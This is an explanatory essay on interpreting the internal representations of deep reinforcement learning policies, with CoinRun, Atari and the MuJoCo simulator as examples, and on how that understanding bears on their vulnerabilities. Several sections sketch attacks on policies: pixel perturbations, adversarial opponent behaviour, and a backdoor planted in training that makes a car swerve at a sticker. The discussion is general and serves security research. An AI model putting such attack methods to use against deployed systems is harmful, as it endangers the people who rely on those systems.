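# Interpreting the Learned Representations of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies, and What This Tells Us About Their Vulnerabilities

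## Policy networks, their representations and what it means to interpret them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network to choose its actions. The network takes in an observation, such as a camera frame or a video game screen, and outputs a probability for each available action. This mapping from observations to action probabilities is the agent's policy. Huang, Papernot and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that such policies had reached superhuman scores on Atari games and at Go, and had learned to walk, to handle objects with robot arms and to drive in the real world.

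The people who build a policy choose its reward and training procedure, but training determines how the finished network gets from a frame to an action. One question is whether anyone can work out, by examining a trained policy's internals, what it detects in its observations and how that governs its actions. A more practical question is whether this knowledge would let anyone foresee how an adversary could make the policy fail. Researchers usually compare policies with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories, because they developed many of the methods for interpreting networks on classifiers.

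### One frame through a policy network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (*Understanding RL Vision*, 2020) trained a policy small enough to follow layer by layer. It plays CoinRun, a platform game where a character must get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. At each step the network receives one frame of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. It has no memory of earlier frames, so the game draws two shaded squares in the top left corner of the frame to show the character's speed.

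The first layer is convolutional. It slides 16 filters, each seven pixels by seven, across the frame and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. This produces one grid of numbers, or activations, per filter, and each grid is called a channel. The network sets negative activations to zero, and a pooling layer then merges each two-by-two block into a single number. Four more convolutional layers, with 32 channels each, and three more pooling layers make the grids coarser, and each number in them depends on a wider patch of the frame. Next come two dense layers, of 256 and 512 units, in which every unit takes input from all the activations in the previous layer. The last layer has ten units.

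Nine of these ten numbers are scores for the game's nine actions. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

π(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum over all actions b

Here s is the network's input and a is an action. The agent samples its next action from this distribution, so a good policy will occasionally make a bad move by chance.

The tenth number is the value, an estimate of the total future reward the agent will collect from the current state. In CoinRun the only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value amounts to the probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each remaining step. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the value should be about 0.90 times the bonus.

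A network with both kinds of output is called an actor-critic network, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) gives each output its own final layer and has them share all the earlier layers. This makes the network easier to study, since one set of hidden layers feeds both outputs. However, something in those layers that changes the value estimate does not necessarily change the choice of action, so a researcher who wants to explain behaviour has to check its effect on the action separately.

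An image classifier has the same sort of layers. The last one outputs a score for each category, such as "bus" or "dog", softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program reports the most probable category. There is no value output. A bigger difference is that a policy's action helps to determine the next frame, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. For example, a driving policy that drifts to the left will soon receive images of the left-hand verge.

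### Two training objectives

Supervised learning, the usual way to train a classifier, starts from a fixed collection of images x, each with its correct label y. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the cross-entropy loss small:

L(θ) = −E[ log p(y | x; θ) ]

Here, p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and E is the average over the collection. The loss on an image is 0.22 if the network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it assigns a probability of 0.1.

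Reinforcement learning has no correct labels. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward r at each step, and training adjusts the weights to make the expected discounted reward large:

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The average is over whatever the policy encounters when it acts, so, as Huang and colleagues point out, the training data depend on the training algorithm and even on the network's random starting weights.

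Mnih and colleagues also trained their networks on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The network received only the current frame, and the reward was proportional to the car's speed along the centre of the track. After about 12 hours of training, their best method reached roughly 75 to 90 per cent of a human tester's score, although the reward did not specify which frames called for braking or what the edge of a road looks like.

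Policy-gradient methods are one way to get from a bare reward to a change in the weights. For each step they estimate the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic's value estimate had predicted. They then move the weights in the direction

∇ log π(a | s; θ) × A

which makes an action more probable if its advantage was positive and less probable if it was negative. Apart from the factor A, this is the update a classifier would get if the chosen action were the correct label. *Similarities between policy gradient methods in Reinforcement learning and supervised learning* (2019) sets the two objectives side by side, with the expected reward or advantage in the place of the true label. It is a poor substitute for a label, though. It is a noisy estimate, and it grades only the action that the agent happened to take.

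Many of the policies that researchers have tried to interpret or attack were trained with one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), alternates between collecting experience and making several rounds of updates on it. It removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction (20 per cent worked best in their tests) from its value before those updates. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates, for each action, the expected discounted reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so there is no separate policy output.

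PPO trained the CoinRun policy and is also used outside games. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses PPO's objective as the starting point for training language models.

### Representations, features and channels

The hidden layers lie between the frame and the outputs. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of activations in these layers, together with what that pattern encodes. In the CoinRun network's third convolutional layer, each position has 32 activations, one from each channel. We can think of these as a point in a 32-dimensional space, the layer's activation space.

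A feature is a neuron, channel or direction in activation space that responds to one identifiable thing, such as a coin. A direction is a weighted mixture of channels. The dot product **v** · **a** measures how strongly the direction is active at a given position, where **v** lists the weights and **a** lists the channels' activations at that position. A single channel is the simplest case, with one weight equal to 1 and the rest 0. Channels are part of the architecture before training starts, but calling one a feature is a researcher's claim about what it responds to, and that claim can be wrong.

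An interpretation of one part of a network is often wrong because that part can respond to several unrelated things. Hilton and colleagues found a direction in their CoinRun policy that responds strongly to coins, but also to one of the speed squares in the corner of the frame when the character is moving right at full speed. Researchers call a neuron that behaves like this polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Researchers try to separate these features with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

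The word "feature" has no settled definition, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field by 29 researchers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature's activation both to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. A weaker definition, which requires only that the activation respond to the concept, suits work on policies better because it lets a researcher report a coin detector without yet claiming that the detector affects how the agent plays.

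### Three strengths of interpretation

The claim that one channel of a driving policy detects lane markings could mean three things, which need very different evidence.

The weakest evidence that a channel represents lane markings is a correlation, in which the channel is active when markings are in the frame and quiet when they are not. Researchers establish this by collecting the inputs that activate the channel most strongly, or by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen concept from the activations. Both methods are easy to use but can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which people interpreted the same direction in a language model very differently depending on which collection of texts the examples came from, and other work in which arbitrary directions yielded plausible explanations. A probe can also succeed on activations that do not affect the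 output. The supposed lane channel may therefore respond to any bright stripe, or the steering may not depend on it.

A saliency map is an image that marks which parts of the observation most affect the output. It can show that the stripe at the edge of the road influences the steering, but not how the layers in between represent the stripe or use it.

Researchers can get stronger evidence by intervening, which means changing an activation or a weight and checking whether behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts. If the channel detects lane markings and the policy relies on them, silencing it should make the car wander out of its lane but still stop for obstacles. Hilton and colleagues tested a CoinRun agent this way by altering the weights so that later layers no longer received a direction they had identified as a buzzsaw detector. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent lost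 to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while losses to left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16 per cent. This is good evidence that the direction carries information about buzzsaws and that the policy uses it. However, an intervention does not show that a feature is the only route by which the information travels. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an identified causal pathway may be one of several that jointly produce a behaviour.

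The most demanding claim is about how the network's weights compute the feature from its input and how later layers turn the feature into an action. Researchers describe such an explanation as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them. One strict test of the explanation is to build the part by hand. Sharkey and colleagues describe how an earlier team worked out how an image classifier detects curves, then replaced parts of the detector with simple handmade ones. This kind of work is scarce. According to the same review, the field concentrates on activations and pays little attention to how weights produce them. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), a paper on networks that control robots, found relatively little interpretability research of any kind in robotics.

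The strength of a claim determines how it can help somebody worried about attacks. A correlation suggests where to look. A successful intervention supports the prediction that the car will leave its lane if an adversary finds a way to suppress the lane feature. Only an account of the weights could let us predict which unfamiliar patterns, such as a row of white bollards or a crack in the asphalt, will activate the feature when there is no lane marking.

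### What counts as a vulnerability

All policies fail sometimes, and a failure is not always due to a weakness in the policy. If a bridge collapses under a car, even the best driver falls with it. A useful definition of vulnerability therefore needs to compare the policy with another one, and regret measures this difference. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes regret as the difference in expected reward between the agent's policy and a reference policy. A vulnerability is a situation that an adversary can bring about and in which the policy has large regret relative to a capable policy with the same observations and actions.

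Take a car whose policy came out of a simulator like the one above, and an adversary who wants it off the road.

The adversary might get into the camera feed and alter the frames before they reach the network, without changing the road itself. This is an attack by perturbed observations. Huang and colleagues studied attacks that either shift each pixel by at most a tiny amount, which a passenger looking at the frame would not notice, or change a few pixels by a lot. They suggest that an adversary without access to the feed could also confuse a lane-following policy, by putting paint in well-chosen places on the road surface.

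Other road users have no such control over pixels. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that drivers and pedestrians can affect the camera image only in physically realistic ways; they cannot make a building disappear. But they can choose how to move. If the driver of the car in front has learned by trial and error which odd but possible manoeuvre makes a particular policy swerve, that policy faces an adversarial opponent, even though every frame it receives is genuine. In Gleave and colleagues' tests, the attacker can watch the victim policy's actions as often as it likes but has no access to its weights or activations, and the victim does not learn from its defeats. They justify keeping the victim fixed on the ground that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

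An adversary plants a backdoor by tampering with training before the car is on the road, for instance by adding episodes in which swerving earns a reward whenever the vehicle ahead carries a certain yellow sticker. The finished policy drives well in any test without the sticker. Later, the adversary needs only a sticker to trigger the swerve, without access to the camera or any driving skill. An investigator at least has something definite to look for, because the adversary has put a specific response into the weights.

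Failures on unfamiliar inputs are common enough even in policies that nobody is attacking. For example, a car can end up in a ditch when snow covers the lane markings on a road unlike any in training. The CoinRun agent fails about one level in 200, in one case because a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw until it was too late to avoid it. Such a failure becomes a vulnerability once an adversary can cause it, for example by sweeping snow over the markings.

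Unfamiliar behaviour only partly explains why attacks on policies succeed. Gleave and colleagues tested this by pitting their victims, simulated robots, against opponents that moved at random or did not move at all, neither of which the victims had met in training. In sumo wrestling and in a game of blocking a runner, these opponents won less than 1 per cent of the time, far less often than opponents trained to exploit the victim. In a penalty shootout they won as often as 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone can often defeat some policies.

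## The argument that policies are harder to interpret than classifiers

People who think that policies are harder to interpret than image classifiers can give five reasons:

1. A classifier's labels tie its late features to categories that people already use, whereas actions and values do not.
2. A policy generates its own training data, which keep changing as it learns, and this can damage its representations.
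3. Many environments look so uniform that a policy can score well by using shortcuts.
4. The meaning of a unit may depend on what the policy remembers and on what it will do next.
5. The training algorithm affects what the network represents, so what researchers learn from one policy may not apply to another.

There is good evidence for parts of all five reasons. But the reasons are about networks, and the conclusion is about how hard people find it to understand those networks, so each reason needs a further step to support the conclusion.

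### Labels and actions

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020), a network trained on labels learns similar representations for images with similar labels. In the late layers of an animal classifier, a researcher can therefore expect to find images of dogs close together, and already has the word "dog" for what they have in common.

A policy's outputs are less helpful than a classifier's. In CoinRun, jumping is right when there is lava or an enemy ahead. The value is a single number, and frames that look nothing alike can have the same value. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (2022), a study of networks that copy an expert's actions, illustrates this with rows of example images. It can be easier to see that two photographs both show a bird than that "up" is the right action in two game frames.

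If a classifier trains for long enough, its last-layer activations for all the images in a category converge on nearly the same point, which is called neural collapse. *Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025) describes a similar effect in policies, called action collapse, in which all the states that call for the same action end up with nearly the same activations. It appeared clearly in a car-racing game and in a grid world of eight squares, set up so that the agent would visit every state equally often, but it did not appear in Breakout or Pong. So policies for ordinary video games may not sort their inputs by action as cleanly as classifiers sort theirs by category.

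However, a label only describes a classifier's output. The label "dog" does not help researchers identify a detector for fur or for curves. A classifier can also reach the right label using features that few people would guess. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognised elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Conversely, Hilton and colleagues could identify a buzzsaw detector in a CoinRun policy, which has no output for buzzsaws, because they knew what was in the game. The lack of labels makes the last layer or two of a policy harder to interpret, but it is much less clear that it matters in earlier layers.

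### Moving targets, dormant neurons and low rank

Unlike a classifier's fixed pictures, a policy's frames change as it improves, because a beginner rarely gets to the end of a level. Often the training targets change too. A DQN trains its estimate for a state and action towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, according to a slightly older copy of the network itself. When the network's estimates change, so do its targets.

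One possible result is that neurons fall silent. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each neuron i in a layer of H neurons the score

s(i) = E|h(i)| / ( (1/H) Σ E|h(k)| ), with the sum over all neurons k in the layer

where h(i) is the neuron's activation and E is the average over inputs. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. For example, if the average neuron in a layer has a mean activation of 0.5 and this one has 0.01, its score is 0.02. It counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.025 but not at a threshold of 0, which picks out only neurons that never activate.

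The share of dormant neurons grew steadily as DQN agents trained on Atari games. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The number of dormant neurons fell during training when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when the researchers periodically reshuffled them, with a jump at each reshuffle. They then trained an agent on a fixed set of recorded games instead of data it generated itself. Dormant neurons still built up, but their number fell when the researchers also replaced the training targets, which normally change as the agent learns, with fixed random ones. The moving targets therefore seem to be the main cause, rather than the policy's self-generated data, which is the more obvious difference from a classifier.

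A representation can also lose dimensions while most of its neurons stay active. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, measured this in PPO agents. They recorded the activations of the last hidden layer on a batch of inputs, arranged them in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, and computed its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_D, where D is the number of neurons. The feature rank is the smallest k for which

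(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_D²) > 0.99

The rank here is roughly the number of independent directions needed to reconstruct 99 per cent of the variation. For example, with three neurons and squared singular values of 900, 95 and 5, the first direction accounts for 90 per cent of the variation and the first two for 99.5 per cent, so the rank is 2.

The policy's feature rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The MuJoCo tests used four simulated bodies, each tested with two activation functions. The rank declined faster with more rounds of updates on each batch of experience. Performance also eventually collapsed in three of the Atari games and three of the four MuJoCo tasks. In a fully collapsed network, every neuron in the last hidden layer was dead, and the policy gave the same, nearly uniform action probabilities for every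 observation.

Neither Sokar and colleagues nor Moalla and colleagues tested whether a network like this is harder to interpret; they were studying why agents stop learning. The idea that collapse makes a network harder to interpret is an inference, and the extreme case counts against it, since a policy that ignores its observations is very easy to explain. Dormant neurons should not make interpretation much harder either, because Sokar and colleagues deleted them during training without affecting performance. A partial collapse might make it harder. If a policy has to represent as many things as before in fewer dimensions, more of them have to share a direction, and the policy should become more polysemantic. This is plausible, but someone would have to measure it.

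Some evidence suggests that policies can be easier to interpret when fewer of their neurons are active. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) left the convolutional layers of Atari policies at their random starting weights and trained only the later layers with PPO. In a version of Pong without randomness, these policies used one to three of the 64 neurons in the first dense layer, while policies with trained convolutional layers used nearly all of them. Silencing the active neurons lowered the score to −21, the worst possible. In one policy with three active neurons, Norton could separate those that discriminate between actions from those that encode the value, and could predict the value almost perfectly (R² = 0.993). But each of these neurons takes a weighted sum of 3,136 random features, so it may still be hard to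 say what in the picture activates it.

Different measures of damage can give conflicting results. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing $|Q|$ Is Not* (2026) studies agents trained with soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm. In one MuJoCo task, about three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, but its rank had fallen only slightly since learning began. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that in a newer architecture the dormancy score misses neurons that have lost the ability to learn, because it measures only how strongly they activate.

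*Mind the Phase* (2026), which studies walking robots, distinguishes between the rank of a policy's activations, the rank of its weights, and the rank of its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how sensitive each action is to each part of the observation. If the Jacobian's rank is low, the actions depend on only a few directions in the observation. The Jacobian's rank is probably the most useful of the three for finding weaknesses.

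The damage, where it is real, is not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. Sokar and colleagues reduced the number of dormant neurons by periodically giving them fresh input weights. Moalla and colleagues penalized changes in the hidden layers between successive policies, which raised the rank and prevented collapse in two Atari games. The number of dormant neurons also depends on the architecture. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), they accumulated in the deep layers of Impala, a convolutional network common in reinforcement learning, but were far fewer in a variant that averages each channel over all positions before the dense layers.

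### Shortcuts in narrow environments

Norton estimates that about five numbers describe the whole state of Pong: the positions and velocities of the ball and the two paddles. Photographs are far more varied. In a game that simple, a policy may do well without representing most of what a person would notice. Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, is an extreme case. An agent that presses "up" on every frame gets about 65 per cent of the optimal score without looking at the traffic, and between 17 and 25 per cent of Norton's fully trained networks got stuck at that score. In some of the Freeway policies with frozen convolutional layers, silencing the active neurons made no difference. A researcher interpreting these neurons would be explaining something the policy does not use.

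Other shortcuts exploit a small number of training levels. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and has to reject the defective ones. Instead of learning what a defect looks like, it could learn that three objects on the line mean level 1, and that in level 1 it should reject the triangle. They prove that the gap between the policy's average return on its training levels and its average return on all levels is at most

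√( (2D² / |L|) × I(Z; L) )

Here, |L| is the number of training levels, and D is a constant that reflects how large returns can be. I(Z; L) is the mutual information between the actor's representation and the level, which measures how much information the representation contains about which level the agent is in. If I(Z; L) stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound. If the representation contains no information about the level, the gap is zero.

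This explains why narrow training can produce fragile policies, but a shortcut is not necessarily hard to interpret. "Always press up" is a very simple explanation. The rule about the triangle is also easy to state but hard to think of, because someone who expects a defect detector will not look for a level detector. Hilton and colleagues explicitly connect training to interpretability with their diversity hypothesis, the conjecture that interpretable features arise if and only if training is diverse enough. Without a hypothesis like this, shortcuts give us reason to expect surprises, but not to expect that policies will be harder to interpret. Classifiers also learn shortcuts, as the example of the anglers' fingers shows.

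### Memory and future behaviour

Unlike the CoinRun policy, many policies use recurrent networks, which have a memory because they carry some activations over from one step to the next. The same frame can then produce different activations depending on what came before, so the frames that most activate a neuron may not show what it responds to. Some units may represent moves the agent has not made yet, as in the planning circuits that researchers have found in policies for the puzzle game Sokoban.

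Even without memory, the value of a state depends on what the particular policy will do from there on, whereas the label on a photograph does not depend on how good the classifier is. When a character is standing in front of a lava pit, the value is low if the policy usually mistimes its jumps and high if it almost never does. A feature that lowers the value whenever there is lava ahead may therefore fade during training as the policy gets better at jumping, although the lava looks the same. A researcher with only a set of frames could not explain this change.

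Recurrent networks trained on labels have memory too, so the difficulty with memory does not really come from reward. Researchers can also check their interpretations against a policy's future behaviour. If they think a unit represents a plan to turn left, they can let the agent carry on and see whether it turns left, or change the unit and see whether it turns right. That takes more work than looking through images, but it may well produce better evidence.

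### How the algorithm shapes the representation

Two policies can play equally well but organise their observations differently. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) shows this using two kinds of similarity between states.

Consider a grid of two squares by two, where the agent starts at the bottom left and the goal is at the top right. The other two corners are mirror images of each other. From the top left the agent should go right, and from the bottom right it should go up. The best actions differ, but if we reflect the grid and swap "up" with "right", the two situations are the same. In general, a transformation g of states and actions is a symmetry of the task if it preserves both the transition probabilities P and the rewards r:

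P(s, a, s′) = P(g(s), g(a), g(s′)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), g(a))

Two states are symmetric if such a transformation maps one onto the other. Two states can also be similar just because the same action is best in both.

Halvagal and colleagues trained a DQN and a PPO agent to find the goal in a maze, and both solved it. Their networks were identical except for the output layers. The researchers recorded the activations for every state and computed the cosine similarity between pairs. The DQN had similar activations for symmetric states but not for states with the same best action. In the PPO agent it was the other way round. Overlap between the two kinds of pair cannot explain the PPO result, since only 5 per cent of the pairs with the same best action were also symmetric.

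DQN also reuses old experience, whereas PPO learns from its current behaviour. The researchers therefore trained a third agent with Deep SARSA, which estimates values as DQN does but learns from current behaviour as PPO does. Its representations resembled the DQN's, so the learning objective seems to matter more than the source of the data. The same pattern appeared in a pole-balancing task and in Pong, although symmetry had a weaker effect in both, especially Pong.

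There can be a similar split inside a single agent. Garcin and colleagues compared PPO agents whose actor and critic share their hidden layers with agents that have separate networks for the two. They trained them on Procgen, a set of games that includes CoinRun, and estimated how much information each representation carried. These are the changes relative to a shared representation:

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
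|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| the value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| which action the agent took between two consecutive frames | +23% | −48% |
| whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues define an optimal representation as the smallest one that still allows the best possible output. In the assembly line example, the actor's optimal representation has only two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic's has to encode how many parts are left to inspect, which depends on the level, because that number affects the remaining reward. A shared representation has to serve both the actor and the critic, so a researcher who finds a counter of remaining parts there may have found something that only the critic uses.

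These results are a reason not to generalise from one policy to another, since an account of a DQN's features may be wrong for a PPO agent with the same architecture and an equally good score. But they do not show that either network is hard to interpret. "This agent groups states by what it should do next" is a useful interpretation, and Halvagal and colleagues found it with a simple similarity measure. The early visual layers may also vary less. *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks* (2020) found that two networks trained on different navigation tasks had visual representations about as similar as two trained on the same task. That study varied the task and not the algorithm, so it does not contradict the maze result, but it suggests that some of what researchers learn about one policy will carry over to others.

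### Separating the training method from everything else

Even if policies turn out to be harder to interpret, reinforcement learning may not be the reason. A large classifier trained on photographs and a small policy trained on a video game differ in their images, size and training method. Classifiers have also been studied more, which may partly explain any better understanding we have of them. Sharkey and colleagues cite attempts to interpret individual neurons that go back to 2009, while Halvagal and colleagues remark that relatively few people have tried to characterise the representations of deep reinforcement learning agents.

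*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* gives a reason to think the images matter. It studies behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recorded examples. Behavioural cloning involves no reward and uses the same loss functions, optimisers and architectures as image classification. Yet learning representations in advance, which helps image classifiers a lot, helped little here. The paper concludes that the difference must come from the data. It did not measure interpretability, but the data could easily be what makes policies harder to interpret than classifiers too.

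Classifiers are also an unreliable baseline for this comparison. Their neurons often respond to several unrelated things too, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that current methods for splitting networks into meaningful parts lack solid theoretical foundations. The claim that policies are harder to interpret could therefore mean that they are harder than something we understand well, or only slightly harder than something we mostly don't understand.

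A controlled experiment could largely settle whether policies are harder to interpret than classifiers, and why. Researchers would train a policy by reward and record the frames it sees and the actions it takes. They would then train a second network, with the same architecture and starting weights, to predict the policy's actions from the frames, and check that it plays about as well. A third network, with the same architecture and starting weights, would learn to label the objects in the same frames. People who did not know which network was which would interpret features from all three, and the researchers would score the interpretations by how well they predicted activations on new frames and the effects of interventions. If only the reward-trained network were hard to interpret, the cause would be the training method. If both networks that choose actions were harder to interpret than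 the one that labels objects, the cause would be the lack of object labels. If all three were equally hard, the cause would be the game or the architecture.

In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to the first half of this design. They trained 250-unit recurrent networks on a small decision task, some with PPO and some with cross-entropy on the correct answers. The input was seven numbers rather than an image. A cue indicated which of two noisy signals to attend to, and after a delay the network had to report that signal's direction. Training stopped once a network reached 95 per cent accuracy.

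The researchers then held the signal on long enough for the network's activity to settle. It nearly always settled into a fixed pattern in the networks trained on correct answers, but often kept oscillating in the PPO networks, particularly when the signal was ambiguous, and more so when the starting weights were spread more widely. *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* also found a difference between the two training methods in recurrent networks that control a simulated primate arm. Only the reward-trained networks matched recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys making the same movements. So the training method can change how a network works even when the task and architecture stay the same.

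It is less clear which of Kononov and colleagues' networks are easier to understand. The fixed patterns in the networks trained on correct answers are easier to describe than the oscillations in the PPO networks. But the PPO networks' units were more neatly grouped. One group responded to evidence for one answer, and another of about the same size responded to evidence for the other, whereas the groups in the networks trained on correct answers were typically uneven. Units in the PPO networks excited others in their own group and inhibited those in the opposing group, which is a well-known circuit for making a choice.

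## Training diversity and readable features: the CoinRun experiments

Hilton and colleagues tried the same interpretability method on their CoinRun policy and on an image classifier. It produced recognisable pictures for the classifier but only clouds of colour for the policy. They thought this was because CoinRun has too little visual variety, not because the policy was trained with reinforcement learning, and they proposed a general hypothesis about when interpretable features arise.

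### Clouds of colour

Feature visualization is a method for finding out what a neuron responds to. A researcher starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. If the neuron detects dog snouts, the resulting image should look something like a dog snout.

The classifier was GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first-layer pictures were comparable for the two networks, because a first-layer neuron only measures how closely a small patch of pixels matches a fixed pattern. In deeper layers, the method still worked for GoogLeNet but failed for the policy.

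The researchers tried several ways to fix this, but none noticeably improved the pictures. Feature visualization usually shifts the image by a few random pixels between adjustments so that the result does not depend on exact positions, and they tried larger and smaller shifts. Because the clouds contained a lot of extreme colours, such as pure magenta, they also penalized strong first-layer activations. This shrank the extreme patches but revealed nothing underneath. They also retrained the policy on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites (the images of characters and objects), added noise to the frames, and briefly tried adversarial training, in which a network is trained on attacks so that it learns to withstand them.

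They concluded that CoinRun does not require much visual ability. A few pixels in the right arrangement may be enough to tell a buzzsaw from a box, and a shortcut like this works because the game's frames are so alike. *Network Randomization* (2019) lists only 34 backgrounds, six types of ground, five characters and nine obstacles. But feature visualization searches among all possible 64 by 64 pixel images, hardly any of which look like CoinRun, so it may find patterns that strongly activate the shortcut but look nothing like a buzzsaw.

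If CoinRun itself makes networks hard to visualize, networks trained on it with supervised learning should be hard to visualize too. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) used supervised learning on about 900,000 examples to train networks to predict the game's reward from the frames before and after each action. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. The networks predicted rewards well on new examples from the same source. But when Filan optimized frames for a high predicted reward, he mostly got random-looking shapes that changed from pink to cyan, with predicted rewards averaging about 700. This shows that feature visualization can fail on CoinRun without reinforcement learning, though it is not a controlled comparison because his networks were much larger than Hilton and colleagues' policy.

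### Attribution from a hidden layer

Hilton and colleagues had more success with real frames. They used a few thousand from the agent's play, picked out 16 directions in the activation space of the third convolutional layer, and displayed the patches that activated each direction most strongly. They could name what most directions responded to, such as coins, buzzsaws or the left end of a platform. However, the strongest examples can mislead. The top patches for one direction all contained buzzsaws, but during play that direction was often active on platforms without any.

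Examples like these also do not show whether the rest of the network uses a direction. The researchers therefore used integrated gradients to measure how much each activation contributed to the value estimate. Let A(x) be the third layer's activations on frame x, and let F be the function that the later layers compute from them, so that the value is V(x) = F(A(x)). The contributions are

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

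where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. In other words, we turn the activations up gradually from zero to their actual levels, average the value's sensitivity to each activation along the way, and multiply this average by the activation. The contributions add up to V(x) − F(0), which is how much the value differs from what it would be if the whole layer were silent.

For example, suppose the layer had just two activations, c for coins and b for buzzsaws, and

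F(c, b) = 0.7 + 0.05c² − 0.1b

If c = 2 and b = 1, the value is 0.8, which is 0.1 more than with a silent layer. The sensitivity to c is 0.1c, which rises from 0 to 0.2 along the path and averages 0.1, so the coin contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The buzzsaw contributes −0.1, so the total is 0.1, which matches the increase in value. A cruder method using only the sensitivity at the end of the path would give a contribution of 0.4 for the coin, and the contributions would no longer sum to 0.1.

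A real frame has a contribution for each of 32 channels at every position, which is too many to inspect. The researchers put the contributions from their sample of frames into a matrix M, with one row per position in each frame and one column per channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates M as a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a direction, or mixture of channels, and W records how strongly each direction is present at each position. Contributions can be negative, so the researchers first separated the positive and negative parts of each row of contributions. For example, (0.2, −0.1) becomes (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1). Factorizing contributions rather than activations favours directions that affect the value. Most of the resulting directions were close to single channels.

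The researchers gave each direction a colour, overlaid the colours on the frames, and displayed positive and negative contributions separately. In one frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total contribution. This fits the idea that the policy recognises objects from a few pixels.

Some contributions had an unexpected sign. In the same frame, the buzzsaw direction raised the value at one position and lowered it at the next. The researchers' best guess is that this happens when objects tend to appear together, as coins and long walls do at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value by two percentage points, the network can add one for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Little in training favors the first option, although it is easier to interpret. For the same reason,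 a policy may learn to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, as other researchers found when they moved the coin.

### False detections and weight edits

Hilton and colleagues looked for mistakes by searching for steps that turned out much better or worse than the policy's value estimate predicted. In one case, the estimated chance of finishing the level rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin direction. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the agent's character, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw direction.

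These errors, which the researchers called hallucinations, suggest what an adversary might try, such as painting a yellow-brown curve next to a wall. But both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, and a false coin that changes only the value estimate would not help an adversary much.

The weight edits do concern behaviour. If **v** is the direction to remove, the researchers built the matrix

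P = I − **vv**ᵀ / ‖**v**‖²

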